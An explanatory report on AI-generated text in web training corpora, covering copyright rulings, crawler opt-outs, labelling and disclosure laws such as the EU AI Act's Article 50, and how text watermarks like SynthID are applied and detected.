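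*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled how the law limits AI training on human works by 5 November 2026. For now, how a developer obtained a work may matter more than how it uses it. Baker Botts (2026) notes that the California rulings do not broadly protect companies that acquired or kept works unlawfully.

Large developers also buy licences, which raise Ah only for the company that pays. According to press reports, Google's deal with Reddit is worth about $60 million a year, OpenAI's deal with News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's deal with the New York Times $20–25 million a year. Such deals often cover the display of current articles as well as training, so the prices don't measure the value of the training data alone.

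### The European opt-out

European law relies less on judges' views of fairness, because rightsholders can opt out of the general exception for text and data mining. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. In 2024 a Hamburg court let LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, rely on the research exception, although companies also train on its data. Opting out may therefore keep a photograph out of a company's own crawl but not out of every dataset the company can download.

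The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting rights reservations, which rightsholders use to opt out of text and data mining. The copyright exception for text and data mining also has limits where nobody has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, holding that the exception did not cover copies stored in a model.

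### How much text have site owners withdrawn?

Site owners can block crawlers without a court ruling. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues studied the websites behind three large training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They found that within about a year, robots.txt restrictions had grown to cover roughly 5% of the tokens in C4 and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of the tokens in C4.

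Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, put the loss from robots.txt at 5–7% across the three corpora in April 2024. They then checked FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, against robots.txt files from January 2025. Excluding every site that blocked any AI crawler on their list removed 8% of the corpus's tokens. The figures cover different corpora, so they can't be used to measure how fast restrictions grew.

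Among the 20 sites that lost the most documents, at least one had blocked ByteDance's crawler by 2021. OpenAI's crawler began to appear on blocklists in mid-2023, and by mid-2024 these sites were blocking crawlers from more of the large technology companies. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It can refuse to send a page even to a crawler that ignores robots.txt.

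The effect on the synthetic share depends on which restrictions a developer obeys. Take 100 pages from the August 2026 crawl, 24 of them synthetic by the estimate of Visokay and colleagues, and assume that every restricted page is human-written. The calculation applies the percentages from the older corpora, which count tokens, to pages:

| What the developer removes | Human pages left | Synthetic pages left | Synthetic share |
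|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 24 | 24% |
| Sites with robots.txt opt-outs (8%) | 68 | 24 | 26% |
| Everything restricted by terms of service (45%) | 31 | 24 | 44% |

Robots.txt opt-outs raise the synthetic share by at most about two percentage points, because some of the restricted pages are also synthetic. The much larger rise in the last row is unlikely at present, because American courts generally refuse to enforce terms that a website merely posts.

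These averages combine old and new text, which restrictions affect differently. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt only at the time it visits a page. If a newspaper blocked it in 2023, the paper's articles from 2015 remain in the old releases, but its articles from 2026 never enter the new ones. Restrictions therefore remove human text mostly from the years when AI text is most common, so the newest part of a corpus probably contains a larger share of AI text than the table shows.

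### Training without the opted-out sites

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the missing text matters. They trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They used all of FineWeb-Edu for the first model and only its text from sites that had not opted out for the second. For the third, they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

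All three models averaged between 42.5 and 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The second model scored highest, but its lead comes from a single test, WinoGrande, where guessing between two answers would score 50%. Without that test, the second model averages 41.1 and the first 41.4. Both differences are too small to mean much.

Although the averages don't show it, the model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that this was because it lacked scientific pages, which contain many tables, and newspaper articles, which can help a model recognise false claims.

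Medicine showed the clearest loss. The researchers took models trained without opted-out sites and continued training them with blocked medical pages added back. In a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, this raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of public-health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, the public-health and science score rose by 0.6 points and the PubMedQA score did not improve. A small or briefly trained model may be too weak to benefit from specialist text, so these experiments could understate what a much larger model would lose.

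Excluding news sites had less effect than one might expect, partly because other sites republish their articles. Fan and colleagues found that removing the opted-out sites reduced the proportion of documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article only from 0.354% to 0.267%. An AI-written summary could carry an article's facts into the corpus without sharing such a run, so this count would miss it. In that case, the newspaper's opt-out would have replaced human reporting with a model's version of it.

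### Corpora of openly licensed text

Some developers avoid the dispute by using only public-domain or openly licensed works. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text, including research papers, books, code and encyclopaedias. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power.

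That is a good result, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers now train on much more text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, about three times as many as the larger Common Pile run. Common Corpus, a multilingual collection led by the French company Pleias, has about two trillion. Pleias later released SYNTH, the fully synthetic corpus that scored so well with one quality classifier. It built SYNTH from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Strict licensing can therefore lead a developer to use more synthetic text, because a model can generate a much larger amount of text from a small amount of freely licensed human writing.

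Open corpora also differ from the web in age and subject. Most American books published after 1930 are still in copyright, so public-domain novels mainly contain the language and opinions of earlier generations. Government documents and scientific papers are newer but cover a narrow range of styles. A developer who relies on such text probably gets a smaller share of synthetic text than one who uses a recent crawl, but a larger share of old books and official prose.

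Respecting opt-outs is less restrictive than requiring a licence, and it has worked on a larger scale. In 2025, Swiss universities released the Apertus models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. The universities trained the models on up to 15 trillion tokens after removing data from sites that had opted out, including copies made before the opt-out.

### Can a developer rewrite protected works instead?

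A developer who wants the content of a protected work without its wording could have a model rewrite it, then train on the new version. It is doubtful whether this avoids a copyright claim.

The rewriting model needs the original as input, so the developer still makes at least one copy and needs a licence or a legal defence for it. In the EU, a rights reservation would probably apply to that copy. The rewritten text may also infringe. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas, so a new article that uses only the facts from a news report does not infringe the newspaper's copyright. But a version that follows the report sentence by sentence may copy its protected expression, even if most of the words are changed.

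The ROSS case shows how closely a rewrite can follow the original. An expert for ROSS identified memo questions that closely resembled 2,830 headnotes and differed from the underlying opinions. For 2,243 of those headnotes, or 79%, the trial judge concluded that any reasonable juror would have to find that the writers had copied. ROSS did not dispute the copying on appeal, so the Third Circuit did not decide how much a writer must change. People wrote those memos, but there is no obvious reason why a court would be more lenient if a model had written them. The court's remark about ease could also apply to a developer who rewrites a protected chemistry textbook when an openly licensed one covers the same material, since that developer is in much the same position as ROSS.

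Owners would struggle to detect AI rewrites of their pages, since a search for matching passages would miss them. Rewriting also raises the synthetic share of the corpus more than an opt-out alone. If the developer in the table replaced the eight opted-out pages with eight AI rewrites, 32% of the corpus would be synthetic, compared with 26% if the developer left those pages out.

### Does older human data favour established companies?

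If human text becomes harder to get, companies that already have it gain an advantage. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues make this argument about data from before 2022 in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value for its low radioactivity. Later text contains model output that developers cannot reliably remove, and the date on a web page does not reliably identify older text because anyone can change it. Email, messaging and spell-checking companies also hold large private stores of older human writing. Companies with popular chatbots collect ratings from millions of users, which a newcomer without users cannot match.

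Burden and colleagues consider three ways in which European competition law could open up this data:

- Authorities can act against restrictive contracts, such as an exclusive licence that stops a publisher from offering its archive to other developers.
- When companies merge, authorities can require them to give others access to their datasets.
- A competitor can claim that a dominant company is abusing its position by refusing access.

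The first two are fairly easy to use but apply to few cases. The third would apply more widely, but the competitor has to prove that the data holder is dominant and that its refusal shuts the competitor out of a market. The holder can respond that privacy, trade secrets or copyright justify the refusal. Even if the competitor wins, it is unclear whether the holder would have to hand over a copy of the data or could offer federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stays where it is. Germany introduced a data-access rule in 2021 that has yet to prove effective, perhaps because start-ups that need venture capital do not want long legal fights with large technology companies.

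Burden and colleagues therefore propose a system of trusted access. Companies with large uncontaminated datasets would have to share them, for a reasonable fee, with anyone who shows a need. An international organisation could hold the data while a global fund collected royalties, with low or no charges for non-commercial research. The main contributors to the datasets would receive some of the money. The proposal borrows from patent licensing, where owners of patents essential to a technical standard license them on fair terms, and from treaties on sharing the benefits of genetic resources.

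The case for such a system depends on contamination doing real harm. Burden and colleagues concede that the extent of the harm is uncertain and appeal to precaution. DeepSeek's experience is evidence against their argument. The company, founded in 2023, became a serious competitor even though, by its own account, V3's web data contained OpenAI answers. This one success shows that a newcomer can succeed with contaminated data, though not that contamination is harmless.

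The comparison with steel is also weak for public web text, because Common Crawl gives its old releases to anyone. A page in a 2021 release was online by 2021, whatever date it displays. Established companies have a clearer advantage in private messages and licensed archives, though privacy law limits what an email provider may train on.

Open archives could shrink, however. The New York Times and a group of Danish publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their old articles. A newcomer who applies today's opt-outs to old crawls, as the Apertus team did, also loses text that established companies used before the opt-outs existed. Strong rights for authors therefore conflict with easy entry for new developers, and rules for trusted access would have to set which takes priority. A start-up that cannot afford $60 million a year for Reddit's posts is also at a disadvantage, even if synthetic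 text does no harm.

A corpus that ends in 2021 contains nothing about later years, so every developer needs newer material. Recent text that developers can trust to be human-written may become scarcer than old text, and sharing datasets from before 2022 would not provide it.

### Certificates of human authorship

Certified works are one possible source of human-written text. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and readers can look up certified titles in a public database. Another scheme, Not By AI, offers badges for websites and other works that their creators estimate to be at least 90% human-made. Both schemes rely mainly on what creators report about their own work.

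How much a developer could learn from a badge depends on who uses it. Suppose 24% of pages are synthetic, a fifth of human pages carry a badge, and 5% of synthetic pages carry one falsely. Of every 1,000 pages, 152 human pages and 12 synthetic ones have badges, so about 93% of badged pages are human. If the badge brings in readers or licence fees, more publishers of AI text will be tempted to use it. Once a fifth of synthetic pages carry it too, 76% of badged pages are human, the same share as among all pages, and the badge no longer helps developers sort pages. Checking drafts or running detectors on a sample of certified works would discourage false claims, but a free badge would not raise the money to pay for these checks.

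A developer who collected only badged pages would also lose four fifths of the human text in this example. Writers who certify their work are probably among the most likely to reserve their rights, so much of the text that is easiest to recognise as human may require a licence.

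## What must be labelled or disclosed, and who can read the labels?

Several governments now require companies to label what their AI systems produce, whereas badges for human writing are voluntary. A developer who could read those AI labels would not have to guess from the wording which pages in a crawl came from a model. The most important rule for text is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It led Anthropic and OpenAI to introduce text watermarks in 2026, though neither lets the general public check a text for them.

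### The provider's mark and the deployer's label

Article 50 requires the provider, the company that offers a generative AI system, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, and to offer a way to detect the mark. The deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must put a visible label on deep fakes and some published text. When the kettle shop's owner gets an article from a chatbot, the chatbot company must mark it, and the shop may have to label it.

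The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which outputs a provider must mark. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably follow them.

| Output | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| New text written from a prompt | Yes |
| A summary, or a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
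| Corrected grammar and light polishing | No |
| A translation | No |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | No |
| An AI agent's intermediate reasoning | No |
| Messages between machines that no person sees | No |

Several of these exemptions cover material that developers train on in bulk. Machine translations already make up much of the web in less widely used languages, and most language models train on large amounts of code. Reasoning steps are especially valuable for distillation, as the dispute over DeepSeek's R1 showed.

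Text that a developer generates for its own training runs is probably exempt too, if no one reads it as it passes from one model to the next. The developer knows where that text came from and doesn't need a mark. But if the developer later publishes the dataset, others may have to rely on its account of which parts a model wrote.

The deployer's duty covers much less text. It applies only to text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. Even this text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check is not enough.

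An article about descaling kettles probably doesn't concern a matter of public interest. If it claimed that limescale damages the kidneys, the shop's owner would probably have to check the article properly or label it.

European law lets a newspaper publish AI-written articles without a label if its editors check them. It would therefore allow much of the undisclosed AI use that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers, as long as editors had checked the articles. Labels will mostly appear on text that nobody checked, so a developer who used them to filter training data would remove some of the least reliable AI text and keep the rest.

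Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that providers of generative systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

Nobody has to mark output generated before the duty began, which includes almost all the AI text in the August 2026 crawl. Even if every provider complied from now on, nearly four years of chatbot text would remain on the web with no legal requirement to mark it.

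### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves much unspecified. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) sets out specific measures for meeting these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with Article 50, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

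Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs in two ways. They attach signed metadata to the file, so that tampering can be detected, and embed a watermark in the content itself. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

Text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no watermark, because current methods are unreliable at that length. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve. The kettle article has about 1,000 tokens, so the chatbot that wrote it must watermark it.

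The length threshold may exempt few pages in training corpora, because filters often remove very short pages. But a long page can consist of many short outputs. If a shop generates forty 50-word product descriptions one at a time and puts them on one page, that page has 2,000 words that no provider had to watermark.

The Code also restricts the removal of marks. Signatories must try to preserve metadata marks in files that users upload, and their terms or documentation must prohibit deliberate removal of these marks. They may not offer or promote tools for getting around machine-readable marks. Online platforms and search engines that sign are only encouraged to preserve metadata. Like a ban on training, a ban on removing marks in a provider's terms binds only people who accepted those terms.

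A company that only publishes a model's weights has no duty to mark the model's output, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, and not to models themselves. Whoever builds a system with the model has that duty, even if the system is open source. The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark. For open-source releases, it is enough to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

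A company that downloads Qwen3 and builds a tool to fill its own websites with articles may count as a provider, because the European Commission includes organisations that develop a system for their own use. But if the company leaves out the watermark, a regulator would have to notice that the articles were AI-generated and then find out which system produced them.

Signatories must normally give the public a free detector for content the public may see. But they may restrict access to the detector for free-form text, because a less reliable watermark could produce misleading results. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, universities and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end once more reliable detection becomes standard.

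The list of experts includes research institutions but not commercial AI developers. Signatories must give research institutions free access with no limit on volume. A university that wanted to scan a whole training corpus might therefore have a good claim to a detector, but a start-up with the same plan would not. The university would still have to convince the provider that building a corpus is a legitimate need.

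Neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines propose using the marks to filter training data, and both mention training data only in passing. Under the Code, providers should test their marking on data they did not use to train the system. The guidelines give the example of a company that becomes a provider by modifying an existing system with new training data. The stated purpose of Article 50 is to help people recognise AI content and to protect trust in information. A provider may run its own detector over its training corpus, but Article 50 does not require this or entitle competitors to use that detector on their own corpora.

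### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark text

The AI Act has changed what some companies do. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) recorded that OpenAI had a text watermark for research but had not released it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gave compliance with the Act as the reason for marking Claude's text. This is unusually direct evidence that a legal rule is changing the text crawlers will collect, but it does not yet show a change in any training corpus.

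Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, all of which now support text watermarks in Anthropic's own products. The watermarks apply worldwide and cover the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Nearly all the listed models also watermark text when customers use them through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

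For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Developers who generate training data often raise the temperature to get more varied text. The watermark could therefore be less reliable in text generated for training than in ordinary chatbot answers.

Claude's marks also cover more than the law requires. Article 50 exempts light editing and translation, but Anthropic warns that text Claude has only proofread or translated can carry the watermark. The mark therefore shows only that Claude may have processed a text, not that Claude wrote it. If the kettle shop's owner writes 800 words and asks Claude to fix the commas, a detector may flag the result.

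Anyone can use a free online tool to check whether a file, such as a PNG image, has Claude's Content Credentials, which are signed metadata in an open industry format. The text detector is in private preview. Anthropic gives access to the kinds of groups on the Code's list and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. It plans to widen access over time.

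OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach to text. In October 2026, it announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that API customers worldwide will also be able to use it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Researchers will get access to the detector first.

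OpenAI is much more open about other media. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio for the company's marks. Developers can also build the check into their own software through an API. A company assembling an image dataset could therefore look for these marks automatically, subject to OpenAI's terms and any usage limits, but it could not do the same for a text dataset.

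Information Age reported that Google was already embedding its SynthID watermark in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video when Anthropic announced its plans. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID, but worries that overlapping labels and legal notices will confuse people.

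By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers. The European Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Article 50 also binds providers that haven't signed, if they offer their systems in the EU. It still matters that DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't signed, because they publish popular open-weight models that anyone can run without a watermark.

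### Why a developer can't read a rival's marks

Claude's text watermark is a version of Google's SynthID, while OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A detector needs the right secret keys to find a SynthID text watermark, so Google can't read Anthropic's marks just because the two companies share a method. Each company can therefore recognise its own text but needs a rival's help to recognise the rival's.

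This gives the largest chatbot companies an advantage. Suppose that half of 100 new articles are AI-generated. ChatGPT wrote 25 of them, Gemini 10, Claude 5 and various unmarked models the other 10. If every mark survived and every detector worked perfectly, removing the recognised articles would have these results:

| Who filters the articles | AI articles recognised | AI share of what remains |
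|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 33% |
| Google | 10 | 44% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 47% |
| A start-up without access to any detector | 0 | 50% |
| Any developer, if all the detectors were open | 40 | 17% |

The numbers are invented, and real marks don't always survive, but whatever the exact shares, a company that has produced more of the web's AI text can remove more of it from its training data. Opening the detectors would help every developer in the example, including OpenAI, which would otherwise miss 15 marked articles from its rivals.

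The Code may bring this closer. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together in at least one of these ways:

- a standard method for sending a query to the right company's detector and interpreting the answer;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories;
- another solution that works about as well.

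The signpost could be the most useful option for developers. If a text carries a signpost to Anthropic's detector, software that reads it learns that Claude was probably involved, even without access to the detector. The other options might leave access as restricted as it is now, because a shared system can still turn away anyone who isn't a verified expert. Signatories must also protect the content that users submit and generally delete it straight after the check, which would reassure a developer who had to send an unreleased corpus to a competitor.

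### Labelling rules outside the EU

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. Providers must add visible labels to AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels to file metadata. An accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the metadata format. One field records whether the content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. Other fields identify the service that produced the content and the platform that distributed it.

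Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata. They label a post as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if it is missing but the user declares that the content is AI-made, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only other signs of AI. ByteDance and Tencent run large platforms and also train models, so under this law they may be building collections already sorted by origin. A foreign developer who crawls the same posts would need to capture the labels as well as the text.

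The Chinese rules have gaps too. Users can ask for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Copying the words into a new document also does not carry over the file metadata. But if the provider puts the notice in the text itself, a simple search can find it without a secret key.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to providers with more than a million monthly users whose systems generate images, video or audio. It does not cover text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free detector. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start date from January to August 2026. It also requires large online platforms to detect and preserve standard provenance data from 2027. From the same year, websites that host generative AI systems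 for download may not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures. This rule reaches open-weight image generators in a way that Article 50 does not.

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require visible labels and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata on realistic AI-generated audio, images and video. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are AI-generated and use technical measures to check the answers. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI, including text. Providers can often use either a visible label or a machine-readable mark, as long as they also tell the user that the output is AI-generated.

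| Law | Is text covered? | Visible or machine-readable | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes, with watermarks from 200 tokens under the Code | Machine-readable; also visible for deep fakes and some public-interest text | Anyone for file metadata; mainly the provider and approved groups for text watermarks |
| China, labelling measures | Yes | Both, with hidden labels in file metadata | Anyone who sees the label or reads the metadata; platforms must check |
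| California, SB 942 | No | Machine-readable, with a visible label as an option for users | Anyone, through the provider's free detector |
| India, platform rules | No | Both, where technically feasible | Anyone who sees the label; large platforms must check uploads |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes | Either, in many cases | Depends on the mark; no general duty to offer a public detector |

California's law gives the widest access to detection tools but does not cover text. The EU requires watermarks in text but lets companies restrict access to the detectors. For a developer collecting text, the Chinese labels are in principle the easiest to read and also the easiest to remove.

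Companies can follow the strictest rule everywhere or only where they must. Anthropic takes the first approach and marks text worldwide, so a developer in California may collect watermarked Claude text even though Californian law doesn't require marks on text.

### What developers disclose about their training sets

Other laws require developers to describe what they trained on. The EU has required developers to publish a training-data summary for new models since August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to do so for older ones. The Commission's template has separate parts for public datasets, licensed data, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. The synthetic data part covers text that the provider generated, or had others generate, for training.

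Providers report amounts much less precisely. For text, they choose one of three size ranges for the whole training set: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall into the middle range, and so would a corpus a thousand times smaller. A provider that names the models that generated its synthetic data does not have to report how many tokens each one contributed.

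The categories can also hide synthetic text. A provider who downloads UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT dialogues, could list it as a public dataset, and AI-written web pages would go under scraped data. The provider could therefore report no synthetic data of its own even if its model was trained on billions of AI-generated tokens.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, and may add what they used it for.

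Hardly any large developer could truthfully answer no when asked whether it trained on AI-generated data. A company that used 1,000 generated dialogues in the last stage of training gives the same answer as one that generated half of its pretraining corpus. The answer would be more informative if it covered each stage of training separately, since a small amount of text can have a large effect on how a chatbot behaves.

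Companies' other documents can be just as brief. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, lists internally generated data among the model's training sources but gives no amounts. By contrast, the Allen Institute released Olmo 3's training data, so outsiders can count the deliberately generated material and run AI-text detectors on the rest.

The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Both scores came before AB 2013 took effect, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring the law's impact.

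Companies have commercial reasons to keep such summaries short. The AI company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets. A list of data sources could help a competitor. A single figure for the synthetic share of each training stage would reveal much less, and outsiders would learn more from it about the influence of earlier models than they do from a list of categories.

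Even a developer willing to disclose how much of its training data is AI-generated could give an exact figure only for text whose origin it had recorded. For crawled pages, it would have to estimate the share with a detector and report the error rates, as Visokay and colleagues did for Common Crawl. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires such an estimate.

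## Can a training pipeline use the labels to sort its data?

Watermarks could let a developer remove some AI-generated text from a crawl while losing very little human writing. Most of the AI text would probably stay, because much of it carries no mark and detectors often miss the marks that exist. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues already gave sorting training data as a reason to watermark text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), arguing that developers must find synthetic text and exclude it before training.

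### Green-list watermarks

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the scores just before the draw:

1. A program hashes the previous token, which means converting it into a fixed but random-looking number.
2. That number determines which tokens are "green" at this position, for example a random quarter of the vocabulary.
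3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws a token as usual.

The bonus often determines which word is chosen when several would do, but it makes almost no difference when only one fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", because that word's score is already so far ahead. Such text has low entropy, meaning that few words are likely at each point, so it carries a weak watermark.

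A detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the hashing, works out which tokens were green at each position and counts how many of them the text contains. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ (gamma) is the green fraction of the vocabulary. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. Chance alone would produce 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cut-off of 4. Unmarked text should exceed that about three times in 100,000.

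With γ at 0.5, that cut-off caught 98.4% of the 200-token passages generated with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, often because the model was reproducing memorised human text.

In the earlier example of a billion pages, Open Pangram would wrongly flag about 30 million human-written pages, while a green-list test with a cut-off of 4 would wrongly flag about 20,000. But the developer would need a separate test for each AI company's watermark, and each test would add more false alarms.

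Repetition can also make a human-written web page look watermarked. For example, a page might repeat "Barack Obama" fifty times when "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack". A detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

Pages that mix human and AI text are harder to sort. Suppose the 200 marked tokens appear on a page with 800 human-written ones. The whole page then has about 280 green tokens, compared with the 250 expected by chance, and z falls from 4.9 to 2.2. A pipeline that tests whole pages would miss the passage. Testing each passage separately would find it, but would require more tests and produce more false alarms.

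### SynthID-Text's tournament

Claude and Gemini use versions of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe. In its usual configuration it leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes the random draw. A version with three rounds works like this:

1. A program hashes the four previous tokens together with a secret key.
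2. The result gives every token in the vocabulary three random bits, each 0 or 1.
3. The program draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. In the first round, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and a random choice settles ties. The second bit decides the second round and the third bit decides the final. The winner becomes the next token.

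Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament would then need over a billion candidates for every token, so software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

new probability = old probability × (1 + b − r)

Here b is the token's bit for that round and r is the combined probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast", an example from Anthropic, a 50% probability each. If only the bit for "grey" is 1, r is 0.5 and the probability of "grey" rises to 75%. When the preceding words are different, "overcast" will sometimes have the advantage, so neither word becomes more common on average. But if the model is 99% sure of a word whose bit is 0, one round lowers that word's probability only to about 98%.

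The detector recalculates the bits for every token in a text and takes their average. The average should be close to 0.5 in unmarked text and slightly higher in marked text. With 30 rounds, a 200-token text has 6,000 bits. If the bits are independent, only 1% of unmarked texts of that length will average more than about 0.515. Small differences are easier to detect in longer texts.

The early rounds leave a stronger signal than the later ones because each round reduces the randomness left in the choice of the next word. A detector can therefore do better than a plain average by giving the early rounds more weight, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). SynthID-Text also has a detector that learns from examples, but *TextSeal* (2026) reports that it is much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text and needs retraining for each new setting.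 A web crawl contains almost every kind of text, so a plain average may be the safer choice.

### How often detection works

Outsiders can't yet measure how well the companies' own watermarks work, so Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models in September (*Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts and wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, both with and without the watermark. The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of the unmarked text.

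| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for prose at full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code at full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection in code was close to 0.5. Code leaves the model few free choices, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

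A developer therefore can't use this watermark to sort code. The European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, but they are not binding, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that the AI Act's duty to make output detectable covers code too. Under the EU's Code of Practice, prose of 200 tokens or more should carry a watermark, but this detector missed 61% of marked text at 200 tokens.

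The earlier green-list test did much better at the same length, partly because it used a watermark that distorts the model's probabilities. Newer models may also be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues explain that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for the watermark's signal.

Claude's and Gemini's watermarks could be easier or harder to detect than these results suggest, because Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average and the companies haven't published their settings. Watermarks should also be easier to detect in longer texts, including the 1,000-token kettle article.

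### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Watermarks usually survive light editing. In the strictest version of the green-list method, which allows only green tokens, someone could change 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way and still leave the detection z-score at about 6.3. Paraphrasing the text with another model weakens the signal much more because it replaces many of the original word choices, and translation has a similar effect.

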